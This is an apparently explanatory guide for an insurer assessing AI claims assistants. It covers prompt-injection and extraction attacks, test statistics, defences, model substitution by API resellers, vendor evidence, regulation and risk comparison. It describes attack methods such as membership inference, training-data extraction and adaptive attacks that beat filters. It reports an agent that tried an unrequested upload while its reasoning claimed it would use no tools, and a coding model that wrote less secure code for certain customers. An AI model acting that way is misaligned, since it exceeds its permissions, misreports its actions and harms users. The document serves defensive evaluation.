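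A supplier's attack success rate means little without the number of attempts. If each attempt on Opus 4.5 had an independent 4.7% chance of success, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed about 99% of the time. The measured rate was 63%, which suggests that some scenarios were much harder than others, so the average is a poor guide to any particular task.

An attack's success also depends on its route into the system. In *LivePI* (2026), attacks by email succeeded between 2% and 20% of the time depending on the model, but even the most resistant model remained vulnerable through group chats and links to code repositories. The insurer should therefore ask for separate results for letters, websites and each connected tool. Attacks can also disrupt ordinary work. In INFUSE, GPT-4o mini completed 77.5% of its tasks normally but only 62.6% when the material contained an injection.

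### Recovering training data and copying the model

In membership inference, the attacker already has a person's record and wants to know whether it was in the training data. If the data consists of disputed injury claims, the answer alone reveals something private. Models usually predict text from their training data a little better than similar text that wasn't in it. The attacker measures how well the model predicts the record, then compares that with how well it predicts similar records or how well models trained without the record predict it.

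Training-data extraction recovers the content itself. The attacker might give the model the start of a letter and let it continue, or generate a lot of text with it and pick out the passages that look memorised. Microsoft's backdoor scanner uses much the same technique to find poisoned examples, and the technique could equally recover a policy number from the training data.

In model extraction, the attacker sends the model many inputs, records the answers and trains a copy to imitate them. The copy may save a competitor the cost of development, and a fraudster can use it to practise attacks offline. If the insurer's model is built on a known public model, the attacker can start from that same model and has less to learn from the answers.

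### Whose data is at stake

If the insurer sends claims letters to a contractor for fine-tuning, the people at risk include claimants, witnesses and doctors who have never heard of the contractor. The contractor then holds their data in its copy of the letters and possibly in the model's weights. Deleting the letters does not remove data from the weights, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre notes that attackers may be able to recover information from a model that no longer has access to the original data. If the contractor reuses the weights for another client, that client's users could extract the insurer's records, so the contract needs to specify who may keep and reuse the weights.

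The insurer could also reveal strangers' records to its own staff, because the start-up's undisclosed "claims documents" probably came from somebody's customers.

In-house fine-tuning keeps the letters inside the company but can still expose them to people who should not see them. If a model is fine-tuned on files that only the medical team may read, it might repeat a passage to any user, because its weights do not carry the files' access permissions. It is safer to leave such records in the document store, where software can check a user's permission at each request, and to fine-tune on letters without personal details.

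### Setting up the test

The insurer should first write down the outcome it wants to prevent, specifically enough that a tester can count how often it happens. For example, a tester can count how often a letter makes the assistant recommend paying an excluded claim, or how often a user obtains another claimant's policy number. "Resists prompt injection" is too vague to count. The insurer should also state what the attacker can see, how many attempts they get and which inputs they control.

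The tester then attacks the complete system, including the compressed model, the standing instructions, the filters and the tools. The attacks should be adaptive, meaning that the tester knows the defences and changes the attack after each failure. Dziemian and colleagues cite research in which adaptive attacks easily got past defences with a reported attack success rate of 0%. Fixed lists of known attacks are also becoming less useful. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models score close to the maximum on common robustness tests, so it trained an automated attacker to find new weaknesses.

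For membership inference, average accuracy can hide the risk to the people most exposed. An example is a comparison of two attacks on a group of 100,000 people, of whom 1,000 have a letter in the training data.

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Members correctly identified | 60% | 5% |
| False alarms among non-members | 40% | 0.01% |
| Average of the accuracies for members and non-members | 60% | 52.5% |
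| True flags | 600 | 50 |
| False flags | 39,600 | About 10 |
| Chance that a flag is right | 1.5% | 83% |

Attack B looks barely better than guessing on average, but it identifies 50 people with high confidence, while a flag from attack A is almost no evidence that someone is a member. The insurer should therefore ask what share of members an attack identifies at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% or lower. Measuring such a low rate requires many letters the model has not seen, which the contractor should set aside at random before training. If these letters are all newer than the training letters, the test may only detect differences in date.

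To test training data extraction, the contractor can add invented letters to the training data, each with a random six-digit reference number. After training, the tester gives the model the start of each letter and checks whether it completes the number. A random guess would be right once in a million times. Some of the invented letters should appear several times so the tester can also measure how much repetition adds to the risk. To test model extraction, the tester can train a copy using a fixed number of queries to the original, then check how often the two models agree and whether attacks developed on the copy also work on the original.

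### What 300 clean tests prove

Suppose the tester draws 300 letters at random from those the assistant will receive, and none of them causes the harmful outcome. If the true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of 300 clean results is (1 − p)^300. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%

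The result is consistent with a failure rate of nearly 1%, which would mean almost 1,000 failures at 100,000 letters a year. After n tests with no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is roughly 3 ÷ n. The Decoder reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, which would give an upper bound of about 2.3% if the scenarios were an independent random sample.

The tests must also be independent. If the tester wrote 30 letters and sent each one ten times, the insurer has closer to 30 tests than 300, and the bound is nearly 10%.

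Even a perfect random sample does not show how a system will perform against an attacker who searches for failures. If one phrase in ten million makes the assistant recommend payment, a test of 300 random letters will almost certainly miss it, but a fraudster who finds it can put it in every letter. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a coding agent with a 0.00% attack success rate in a commissioned test of 72 scenarios, each run ten times. A researcher's targeted attack later succeeded in roughly 60% to 80% of a small sample. Willison (2026) points out that even 6,000 failed attempts do not guarantee that a more sophisticated attack will fail.

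The insurer needs both a random sample, to estimate how often ordinary letters cause failures, and an adaptive attack, to show how much effort a determined person would need to cause one. The supplier should report the results separately, since combining 300 easy passes with 20 serious attacks would make any failures look rare.

### Comparing the defences a supplier offers

Adversarial training adds attack examples, each paired with the correct response, to the training data. In *Antares-Smaug*, this cut the mean success rate of injected text from 31.2% to 2.7%, although the researchers trained that version only once. The protection may not extend to new conditions. Mamede and colleagues cite a study of deepfake detectors in which the benefits of adversarial training became less reliable on a different dataset.

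The choice of base model can matter as much as the defence. *AnchorRep* (2026) describes a training method that cut the success rate of attack strings reused on new prompts from 51.3% to 1.8% on one Mistral model. On two other models, the success rate was below 1% without any defence.

An input filter is a separate program that checks inputs for attacks before they reach the model. VentureBeat's *Anthropic browser agent hijacked 31 percent before safeguards engaged* reports that two of Meta's safeguards together cut attack success from 17.6% to 1.75% on a public benchmark of 97 tasks. The insurer would need its own test, because its letters differ from the benchmark's tasks and an attacker can adapt to a published filter. A filter that wrongly stopped 1% of genuine letters would hold up 1,000 of the insurer's 100,000 letters a year. Defences can disrupt ordinary work much more than this.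 In the chat-template tests by Fogel and colleagues, one defence left an agent unable to complete any ordinary tasks.

Differential privacy protects training records and does nothing against prompt injection. The developer limits each record's influence during training and adds random noise, so that the finished model would be almost as likely if any one record were missing. A setting called ε, unrelated to the one in the evasion formula, controls how strong the protection is. For any membership inference attack,

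share of members identified ≤ e^ε × false-alarm rate + δ

where δ is a very small allowance for failure. With ε = 1 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, no attack can identify more than about 0.27% of members. With ε = 8, the formula gives a limit above 100%, so it guarantees nothing at that false-alarm rate, though the noise may still help in practice. The supplier should also say whether a "record" means one letter or one person, since somebody with 20 letters gets much weaker protection if it means one letter.

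The Australian guidance groups differential privacy with anonymisation and says that such methods reduce the damage from extraction but do not prevent it. This understates the protection differential privacy gives at low values of ε, although those values require more noise and usually reduce accuracy more.

| Defence | Measured or proven benefit | Cost the supplier should report |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Injection success cut from 31.2% to 2.7% in *Antares-Smaug* | Accuracy on ordinary letters before and after |
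| Input filtering | Attack success cut from 17.6% to 1.75% with Meta's safeguards | Genuine letters stopped and tasks left unfinished |
| Differential privacy | A mathematical limit that depends on ε | Accuracy with and without it, including on rare types of claim |

Attackers beat every model in the competition, so Dziemian and colleagues recommend limiting what an agent can do and keeping outside text away from the part of the system that chooses actions. If the insurer's assistant can draft replies but has no tool for approving payments, a hidden instruction in a letter could spoil a draft but could not release money by itself.

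## Assessing a hosted model and its vendor's evidence

Most of the tests in the previous section also work on a hosted model because they need only a way to send inputs, but most of the earlier checks need files. Suppose another contractor offers the insurer the same claims assistant as a subscription, using a commercial model that stays on its developer's servers. The insurer could not scan the model file for malicious code, read the chat template, look for backdoors in the weights or compare a hash with the maker's, though the developer may have done all of this itself.

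The insurer can still test the model's behaviour through the interface, for example with the look-up of repair shops, postcodes and stock phrases. It should get written permission first, because the vendor may block an account that sends hundreds of attacks. It can also read the vendor's documents, ask for reports by outside auditors, and put promises in the contract. All of this evidence concerns a particular model, so the insurer needs to know whether that model handles its requests.

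### Model substitution and resellers

Model substitution means that a provider advertises one model and answers with another, on purpose or by mistake. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) includes among the possible replacements a smaller model from the same family, a model from a different family and a fine-tuned variant. Providers can save money by substituting a cheaper model, and a buyer can rarely detect the swap from a single answer. The buyer might then rely on a safety report, or on its own acceptance test, for a model it is not using.

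Any company between the buyer and the developer could substitute a different model. Many businesses use a gateway, a service that offers models from many developers through one account. The gateway handles every prompt and answer and can change either. Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, sent test questions to ten commercial gateways and used classifiers to identify the model behind each answer. For GPT-5, the classifiers recognised 97% of answers from the official interface and at least 92% from four of the gateways, but only 13%, 35% and 48% from three others. One gateway charged 63% more for GPT-4o than its published prices implied. A gateway that shortens prompts or adds its own instructions could also change the answers, so a low recognition rate does not prove substitution.

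Some resellers are much less open. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 services that sell access to well-known models in regions where the developers do not offer it, without documenting how they get that access. Individuals with no transparent identity ran 15 of the services, and researchers had used the 17 services in 187 academic papers. The team tested eight models on each of three services. Of the 24 endpoints (the addresses that receive requests), 11 failed a fingerprint check, which compares answers to set questions with those of known models. On two of the services, the model sold as "GPT-5" most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model.

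In four of the 11 failures, the closest match was a larger or newer model from the same developer, so cheap replacements do not explain them all. Passing the check was also weak evidence that a service performed like the official one. The check correctly identified Gemini 2.5 Flash on all three services, yet the model scored 84% on medical exam questions through the official interface and about 37% through the resellers. An insurer would probably not consider these services, and their failure rate is a poor guide to official interfaces. The failures are still a good reason to ask the contractor whether it uses the developer's own interface, a large cloud company's documented version of it, or a gateway.

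### Testing which model is answering

Honest providers run the same model with different settings, such as how randomly it chooses words, which makes substitution hard to detect. A dishonest provider may also replace only some of the answers. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, designed a test to deal with both problems. The tester sends 200 ordinary prompts and uses its own copy of the claimed model to calculate a score for each answer:

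z = (surprise of the answer − expected surprise) ÷ standard deviation

Surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability that the claimed model gives to the text. A provider's settings usually shift all the answers' scores together, and the tester corrects for this. An answer from another model often stands out even after this correction. The tester counts the answers with z above 3 and flags the provider if the count exceeds what the claimed model would normally produce under a range of legitimate settings.

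Mei and colleagues tested 26 honest endpoints for two open-weight models, then built mixtures in which a different model gave 10% of the answers. An audit cost less than $0.16 in fees and needed two to eight minutes on a specialised processor. The method was weakest at detecting an earlier release of the claimed model. In one setting, it never detected this substitute when it gave 10% of the answers, and detected it in only 7% of audits when it gave 25%.

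IRIS, a method from *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026), tests whether an endpoint serves the claimed model. The tester doesn't need the weights, and instead asks the endpoint for random numbers or strings and compares the results with samples from a trusted source of that model. The method relies on the characteristic biases in each model's "random" choices. The table also includes two older methods, which the team that studied resellers checked on six endpoints whose true models it knew.

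| Test | What the tester needs | Share of answers replaced | Substitution detected | False alarms | Requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| API-TAIL | The claimed model's weights | 10% | At least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings | At most 6.9% | 200 |
| IRIS | Samples from a trusted source | 30% | 85% on average | 1.7% | Set by a pilot run |
| LLMmap fingerprint | Answers from known models | 100% | 95% | 3.0% | 100 per endpoint |
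| Model equality testing | Answers from the official interface | 100% | 81% | 4.7% | 600 in total |

These figures come from different models and conditions, and the IRIS average covers only pairs of models that its pilot run could distinguish. A partial swap is much harder to detect than a complete one. With 200 requests and 10% of answers replaced, Mei and colleagues' version of model equality testing detected nothing. Their version of the method from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), which compares an interface with a trusted local copy, also detected nothing.

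API-TAIL works for an open-weight model that someone else hosts, but not for a closed commercial model. The insurer could instead compare the contractor's service with the closed model developer's own interface, but if the developer changed the model, the insurer would have no independent copy for comparison.

A flag is a reason to ask questions, not proof of fraud. IRIS flagged 14 of 15 pairs of providers that offered the same model, and Zhang and colleagues attribute this to real differences in numerical precision and software. In 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with longer ones, API-TAIL flagged a provider that openly adds its own instructions to prompts. At a false alarm rate of 6.9%, weekly audits would produce three or four false alarms a year, so the insurer should repeat a failed test before it complains.

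A pass is even weaker evidence if the provider is determined to cheat. Zhang and colleagues cite work in which a weaker model was fine-tuned to imitate a stronger one's fingerprint. Rare swaps are also hard to catch. In the API-TAIL experiments, an audit raised a flag only when more than five to eight of 200 answers looked unusual. A provider that replaced 1% of answers would replace only two of the 200 on average. An intruder who changed only the answers to letters from one repair shop might not change any of the test answers.

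### Unannounced changes

A provider can also change a model without changing its name. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, monitored 189 endpoints hourly over more than four months. They sent the letter "x" each time and recorded the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. All but three affected open-weight models, whose users might expect the most stability, and none affected the 19 OpenAI endpoints. When the researchers asked about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, while Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details.

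This monitoring would cost about $0.14 a year per endpoint at GPT-4.1's prices, but only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a large gateway, returned the probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces a method that needs only text. It uses prompts on which two possible next tokens are almost tied, because even a tiny change to the weights can break the tie. Daily checks of 53 endpoints over 23 days found eight lasting changes. One matched a provider's public changelog, which recorded that requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model now went to a different model with 14 billion parameters. Hourly monitoring with this method would cost about $0.52 a year per endpoint.

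The same monitoring could help detect tampering, such as a backdoor that an intruder added after the insurer's first measurement. In laboratory tests, the probability method detected changes as small as one step of fine-tuning, but it was much less sensitive to fine-tuning through small adapters. It could not reveal a backdoor that was already there at the first measurement.

An alert does not identify the cause of a change either. In 2025, bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone detected them, and at the peak they affected 16% of requests to one model. The same year, someone changed the standing instructions of the Grok chatbot on X in three incidents, two of which its developer blamed on rogue employees.

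### Questions for the vendor

Interface tests would not have revealed who could edit Grok's instructions, so the insurer has to ask the vendor about this kind of access. The answers in the middle column below may all be true, but the insurer cannot check them.

| Question | Weak answer | Answer backed by evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Where did the training data come from, and who could change it? | "We use high-quality public and licensed data." | A list of sources with collection dates, and the results of checks made before training |
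| Which staff can change the data, weights or standing instructions? | "Only authorised employees have access." | The number of people, a rule that a second person approves each change, and the log of a recent change |
| How do you protect the weights from theft and alteration? | "We encrypt all our models." | A list of where copies exist, a recent outside security test, and records showing that servers check each file's hash before loading it |
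| Which subcontractors handle the model or our data? | "We work with leading cloud providers." | Each company's name, what it receives, and who actually runs the model |
| How do you update the model? | "We continually improve our service." | Dated versions, a changelog that covers instructions and compression as well as weights, and retirement dates |
| When would you tell us about a compromise? | "We notify customers promptly." | A deadline in hours, a named contact, and the record of a past notice or exercise |

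A vendor may have good reasons not to send detailed security records to every customer, but it could instead show them on a screen or let an auditor confirm them. Records the vendor already keeps for its own work, such as change logs, are better evidence than a statement written for the sale, although a dishonest vendor could forge either.

The contractor should answer the same questions about its own work, because it can add instructions, store letters and choose a different model even if the developer's security is excellent.

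### What reports, certificates and attestation cover

Vendors often answer security questions with a link to a certificate or a system card, a developer's own report on how it tested a model. The table separates data poisoning from later tampering because evidence about one may not apply to the other.

| Evidence | What it covers | Data poisoning | Later tampering or substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
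| System card | The developer's tests of a named model | Only if the tests happen to reveal the bad behaviour | No |
| Third-party evaluation | An outside team's tests of one version | Only if the team looked for it and had enough access | Only if the team also checked the live service |
| SOC 2 Type II report | An auditor's opinion on security controls over a period | Only if the controls cover training data | Partly, through controls on access and changes |
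| ISO/IEC 27001 certificate | The management of information security | Only if training systems are in scope | Partly, if the model's systems are in scope |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | The management of AI, including data quality and origin | Partly, through the process but not a test of the model | Partly, through the process |
| Hardware attestation | The software on a protected machine | No | Yes, for the files it measures |

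A certificate applies to a stated scope, which might include the vendor's office systems but not the servers that train its models. The insurer should ask for the scope statement and, for a SOC 2 report, read the exceptions the auditor found. None of the three standards requires the auditor to search the model's weights for a backdoor.

A good system card may cover prompt injection, harmful requests and deceptive behaviour in detail, which can help the insurer decide how much to test. The insurer should also check that the model version in the card matches the one in its contract.

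Hardware attestation provides the most direct evidence of what a server is running. A protected processor calculates hashes of the software it loads and signs them with a key that the buyer can trace to the chip maker. If the signed hashes include one for the weights, the buyer can check that the server loaded the approved file. The buyer also needs evidence that its requests go to that server. The method depends on the chip's security and, like a signature, does not show that the model is sound.

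A cryptographic proof can instead show that a given model produced a given answer, without relying on special hardware. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues cite one system that takes several minutes to produce a proof for a 13-billion-parameter model, which is too slow for a claims assistant.

### Laws and standards

Article 15 of the EU AI Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires high-risk AI systems to have measures, "where appropriate", against data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. The European Commission's *Article 15* page says providers must also declare accuracy levels in the instructions for use, and a buyer can test the system against those levels.

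These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July 2026. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. The insurer's assistant may never be covered, because Annex III mentions risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance but not claims handling.

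Article 55, which *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) also analyses, is more relevant to a hosted model today. Since August 2025, it has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to carry out adversarial testing and protect the models against cyberattacks. These developers report serious incidents to the authorities, so a customer still needs its own right to be told.

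The European standards body ETSI published baseline security requirements for AI in April 2025 and later turned them into a European standard, EN 304 223. The requirements cover the origin of training data, hashes for released components, security testing and major updates. They are voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them, but a buyer can use them as a ready-made checklist.

NIST announced its control overlays for AI in August 2025. Each overlay adapts existing US federal security controls to a particular case, such as using or developing a language model. NIST planned to release the overlays separately, with drafts for public comment. A vendor that claims to follow them should therefore state which overlay and version it follows, and whether that version is final.

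US federal procurement terms deal more with data use than with poisoning. Under M-25-22, a White House budget office memorandum of April 2025, agencies must forbid vendors from training commercial models on non-public government data without consent. Under M-26-04, a memorandum of December 2025, agencies that buy language models must ask for documents such as model cards. The defence authorisation act for 2026, however, orders the Pentagon to write security requirements for the AI it buys, covering risks that include data poisoning and tampering. None of these gives a private buyer any rights, but a private buyer can copy the terms.

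### Contract terms

*Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, the joint guidance as published by New Zealand's NCSC, suggests contract terms on audits, the use of data for training, and continuity of service. The insurer has to make these terms specific enough to enforce.

The contract should fix the exact model version and everything else that affects the answers, including numerical precision, filters and the vendor's standing instructions. A vendor that promised only to keep "the same model" could still compress it or rewrite the instructions. The insurer could ask for 30 days' notice of any change, with access to both versions so it can repeat its tests. The vendor may have to apply an urgent security fix at once, but it can still give notice the same day.

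An insurer with no specialists to send would gain little from a right to inspect the vendor's premises. It would probably gain more from the full audit report, a record of which model version handled each request, and permission to run substitution tests. After a suspected compromise, an outside specialist should be able to examine the relevant logs.

The vendor and its subcontractors should not train on the insurer's letters, replies or staff ratings. This protects claimants' privacy and removes one way to poison the model. The contract should set how long the vendor may keep the data for other purposes, such as detecting abuse.

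The insurer could require the vendor to give notice within 24 hours of first suspecting a compromise, since confirmation may take weeks. The clause should cover tampering with training data, weights, instructions or serving software even if no data leaked, because a clause limited to breaches of personal data would not cover a backdoor that approves fraudulent claims. The insurer also needs a right to suspend payment and end the contract if the vendor breaks these promises. The contractor needs matching terms from the developer, or it may be unable to keep its own promises.

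### What a small buyer can obtain

A small company usually has to accept a large developer's standard terms and is unlikely to win special audit rights or a longer notice period, but it can choose between products. Some vendors offer dated versions, business plans that exclude customers' data from training, and audit reports under a confidentiality agreement. A smaller contractor that wants the sale may agree to more, but it cannot promise things that only the developer controls.

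Regulation gives some buyers more influence. DORA, the EU's rules on digital resilience in finance, requires most insurers to include certain terms in contracts with technology suppliers, including audit rights if the service supports a critical function. A vendor that wants insurers as customers will probably have an addendum ready, so the insurer should ask for it before drafting its own. Trade associations could also negotiate common terms or share the cost of an evaluation.

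Buyers can also change vendors. In the survey by Plexal and GCSCC, 28% of respondents, or about five of the 18, said their organisation had done so because of problems with trust or compliance. Switching is easier if the buyer has kept its test questions and can run them on another model.

If a buyer cannot get a promise of advance notice before the model changes, it can still use statistical tests to monitor the endpoint for less than a dollar a year in fees, plus some staff time, and repeat its own tests when the answers change.

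## Weighing the risks and choosing a source

The insurer now has several kinds of findings: a hash matched, a scan found no trigger, 300 letters passed a test, and a vendor promised to report a compromise within 24 hours. It is safer to decide first which findings rule out a candidate whatever its other merits, and then compare only the candidates that remain, than to give each finding points and add them up. With a points total, a model with an unknown parent could win because its vendor did well on a questionnaire.

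### Conditions that exclude a candidate

| Exclude a candidate if | Evidence that settles it |
|---|---|
| A law, a regulator or a customer's contract forbids its use | The written rule |
| Nobody can say who made one of its parts | The inventory |
| It loads only from a format that can run code, or needs custom code that nobody has read | The list of files |
| A file differs from the maker's published hash and the maker cannot explain why | The hash comparison |
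| The vendor insists on training on claims letters, or refuses to report compromises | The contract |
| It exceeds a limit, set beforehand, for one specific harmful outcome | The test results |

The insurer should write these conditions before it sees any results. Once a contractor has given an impressive demonstration, staff will find reasons to make an exception. If the insurer allows exceptions, it should name the person who can grant one and require the reasons in writing.

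Each condition needs to be answerable with yes or no, and "untrustworthy supplier" is not. The conditions also have to leave the insurer some options. Few makers of large language models publish a full list of their training data, so requiring one would exclude almost all of these models, and the insurer would soon be making exceptions.

In their joint guidance, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies support two of the conditions in the table. They describe avoiding unknown sources as simple but effective, and say that file formats that cannot run code rarely have significant downsides. They also advise buyers to consider who owns a supplier, because an owner can influence a model's performance or bias, and ownership can change. Supplier ownership is much harder to turn into a yes-or-no condition.

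The start-up's insurance model fails the second condition because nobody knows who made the deleted legal-writing model. Suppose three candidates pass: the hosted subscription, the official open weights, and a community derivative of the official model. Volunteers fine-tuned the derivative on insurance letters and documented its parent and data.

### Why likelihood is the weakest input

To compare these three, the insurer needs to estimate how likely a compromise is, how likely its staff or tools are to notice one before serious harm occurs, and how much the harm would cost. It knows most about the harm, since it can look up how many records the assistant can read and how much money the assistant can move. It can partly measure its chance of detecting a compromise, for example by testing its scanner on a backdoor it planted itself.

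The insurer knows least about likelihood, because published counts measure what scanners found, not how often buyers were harmed. Ali and Case found malicious behaviour in about 0.04% of recently uploaded models, but the insurer cannot use that figure as its own risk, because it does not pick uploads at random and their tool looked for malicious code, not backdoors in the weights. Download counts, such as those for the five malicious models of November 2026, do not show how many users were harmed either.

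To turn such a count into a yearly probability of harm, someone would need to know how many organisations ran the file, what it could reach on their systems and how many of them noticed the backdoor, since an organisation that never noticed it cannot report it. The insurer should therefore try a range of probabilities and see whether its decision changes within that range.

### A worked comparison with invented figures

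All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose an undetected compromise would cost the insurer $5 million and a detected one $0.2 million. If p is the yearly probability of a compromise and u is the share of compromises that go undetected, then

expected yearly loss = p × [u × $5,000,000 + (1 − u) × $200,000]

For the hosted model, with p = 0.5% and u = 60%, this gives

0.005 × ($3,000,000 + $80,000) = $15,400

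| Source | Yearly probability | Undetected | Average cost of a compromise | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | 0.5% | 60% | $3,080,000 | $15,400 |
| Official open weights | 0.5% | 40% | $2,120,000 | $10,600 |
| Community derivative | 3% | 50% | $2,600,000 | $78,000 |

The official weights have the lowest expected loss, and the derivative's is far higher than either alternative's. But the derivative's expected loss depends heavily on the 3%, which is a guess. If the true figure were 0.3%, its expected loss would be $7,800, the lowest of the three. The derivative has a lower expected loss than the official weights if the true figure is below about 0.41% ($10,600 ÷ $2,600,000).

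No buyer could show from experience whether a derivative's rate of compromise is above or below 0.41% a year. By the 3 ÷ n rule for tests without failures, showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.41% would take more than 700 years of use without a known compromise, added up across many similar buyers. Even that would work only if buyers noticed every compromise.

The gap between the hosted model and the official weights is only $4,800 a year, which is probably less than the difference in running costs. The insurer should choose between those two on price, quality and the vendor's terms.

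The expected loss also doesn't show whether the insurer could survive the worst case. With these figures, the yearly chance of losing $5 million is 0.2% with the official weights and 1.5% with the derivative. Over five years, the chances are about 1% and 7%. A large insurer might accept either risk, but a small one that would go bankrupt should give the 7% chance more weight than it has in the expected loss.

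### Limiting what the model can do

The insurer can also lower the cost of a compromise. Suppose it restricts the assistant's permissions so that an undetected compromise costs at most $0.5 million instead of $5 million. At the original 3%, the derivative's expected loss becomes

0.03 × (0.5 × $500,000 + 0.5 × $200,000) = $10,500

| Change | Hosted model | Official open weights | Community derivative |
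|---|---|---|---|
| None | $15,400 | $10,600 | $78,000 |
| Derivative's probability is 0.3% | $15,400 | $10,600 | $7,800 |
| Better checks halve the derivative's undetected share, to 25% | $15,400 | $10,600 | $42,000 |
| Limited permissions for the derivative only | $15,400 | $10,600 | $10,500 |
| Limited permissions for all three | $1,900 | $1,600 | $10,500 |

In this example, a derivative with limited permissions is about as safe as the official weights without those limits, so limiting what a model can do may matter as much as where it came from. Limiting permissions also reduces risk more here than halving the share of compromises that go undetected. If the insurer applies the same limits to every candidate, the official weights are still safer, but their advantage over the derivative shrinks from $67,400 to $8,900 a year. The derivative could be worth that difference if it drafts better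 letters.

Several limits would help with the claims assistant. The insurer can block its internet access so that it cannot send data out or download programs. It can let the assistant read only the claim it is working on, so a leak exposes one claimant instead of all of them. It can leave payments to a separate system with its own rules. If the insurer wants the assistant to approve small claims, it can cap approvals at, say, $10,000 a week and have staff check the payments every quarter. The insurer could then lose at most about $130,000 in improper payments before a check, a figure it can calculate without knowing anything about the model.

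These limits also protect against prompt injection. According to CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST, a hijacked agent might send out a user's sensitive data or download and run malicious code. An agent can't do either without internet access.

In October 2026, such a limit stopped an upload before anyone knew what had caused it. *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis* (Wes, 2026) describes how a user asked Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next to write a security detection rule. The model instead tried to upload a test string to an Alibaba Cloud address, although its written reasoning had stated that it would use no tools. The sandbox, run by the AI company Cohere, blocked the connection and would have done so whatever the cause. The security company Check Point repeated the test and found that the destinations varied, which seems to fit a confused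 model at least as well as a planted instruction.

Some limits cost more than they save. If staff spent two extra minutes reviewing each of 100,000 letters a year, at $30 an hour, it would cost $100,000, while the limits on the derivative save $67,500. Reviewing only the 10,000 letters with the largest sums would cost $10,000. Review also fails if staff approve whatever the assistant recommends, so they need to check the claim itself as well as the draft. Blocking internet access costs almost nothing if the assistant doesn't need it.

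Reese and colleagues likewise advise against relying on any single safeguard. They consider it impractical for one organisation to fully vet outside data and models, and recommend combining checks on a model's origin with filtering and monitoring while it runs.

### The case for excluding Chinese models

Some buyers also want to exclude models based on the maker's country. The dispute is mostly about Chinese open-weight models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China set out the case for restricting them in a joint report that their Republican chairmen released on 20 November 2026.

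The chairmen compare these models to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. A congressional committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen expect AI models to be harder to remove, because developers can adapt and rename a model and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. They also argue that a model's behaviour can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect, and that China's government supports cheap models to make other countries dependent on them. Some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

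The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, also emphasises dependence. It argues that widespread use of Chinese models gives the Chinese Communist Party leverage and spreads security weaknesses even if nobody in Beijing acts (CNAS, 2026).

Parts of the chairmen's case have little to do with whether a buyer's own system is safe. The chairmen accuse Chinese developers of using fraudulent accounts to copy the capabilities of American models, and they warn that attackers can use powerful Chinese models to break into networks. Both may be good reasons for government action, but an attacker can download such a model whether or not the insurer uses it.

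The comparison with Huawei is also imperfect. Network equipment needs parts and updates from its maker, while a company can keep running a downloaded model on a disconnected server. The committees' evidence on removing models is mixed. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the delivery company DoorDash told the committees that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could move most other uses almost immediately. Tracing every derivative of a model across an economy would take much longer, which is a bigger problem for a government than for a company with a good inventory.

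### What government and company tests found

CAISI has tested several Chinese models for the US government. In 2025, it found DeepSeek's models far more susceptible to agent hijacking than leading American ones. A newer model from another Chinese company did better. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI put hostile instructions into emails, calendar entries and documents, using the most effective of 31 public attacks for each task. None of them hijacked GLM-5.2. When an automated system searched for new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted them longer than the other open-weight models tested, but not as long as the closed American ones.

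A buyer who judged GLM-5.2 by DeepSeek's results would therefore have been wrong about its resistance to these attacks. CAISI ran the model on its own servers and warned that results through Z.ai's service might differ. It tested capability, hijacking and refusals of harmful requests, but did not look for hidden backdoors.

A company test supports the worry about hidden behaviour more directly. Luria (2026) reports in *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries. We Fixed It* that Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder was 19% more likely to write a hackable application for a US defence contractor than for a Chinese one. When the customer was a Hong Kong democracy group, the model was 28% more likely to write an application that exposed each user's private data to all other users. Telling the model to write secure code did not remove the problem.

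These are relative increases, so if 20% of the Chinese contractor's applications were hackable, a 19% increase would bring the US contractor's share to about 24%. The result shows that the customer's identity affected the code, but not that anyone at Alibaba intended this, because a model can pick up such associations from its training text. Luria's employer, Hirundo, also sells a fix, a modified version of the model in which it found none of the gaps. A buyer that adopts it has to add Hirundo to its inventory as another company that could have tampered with the weights.

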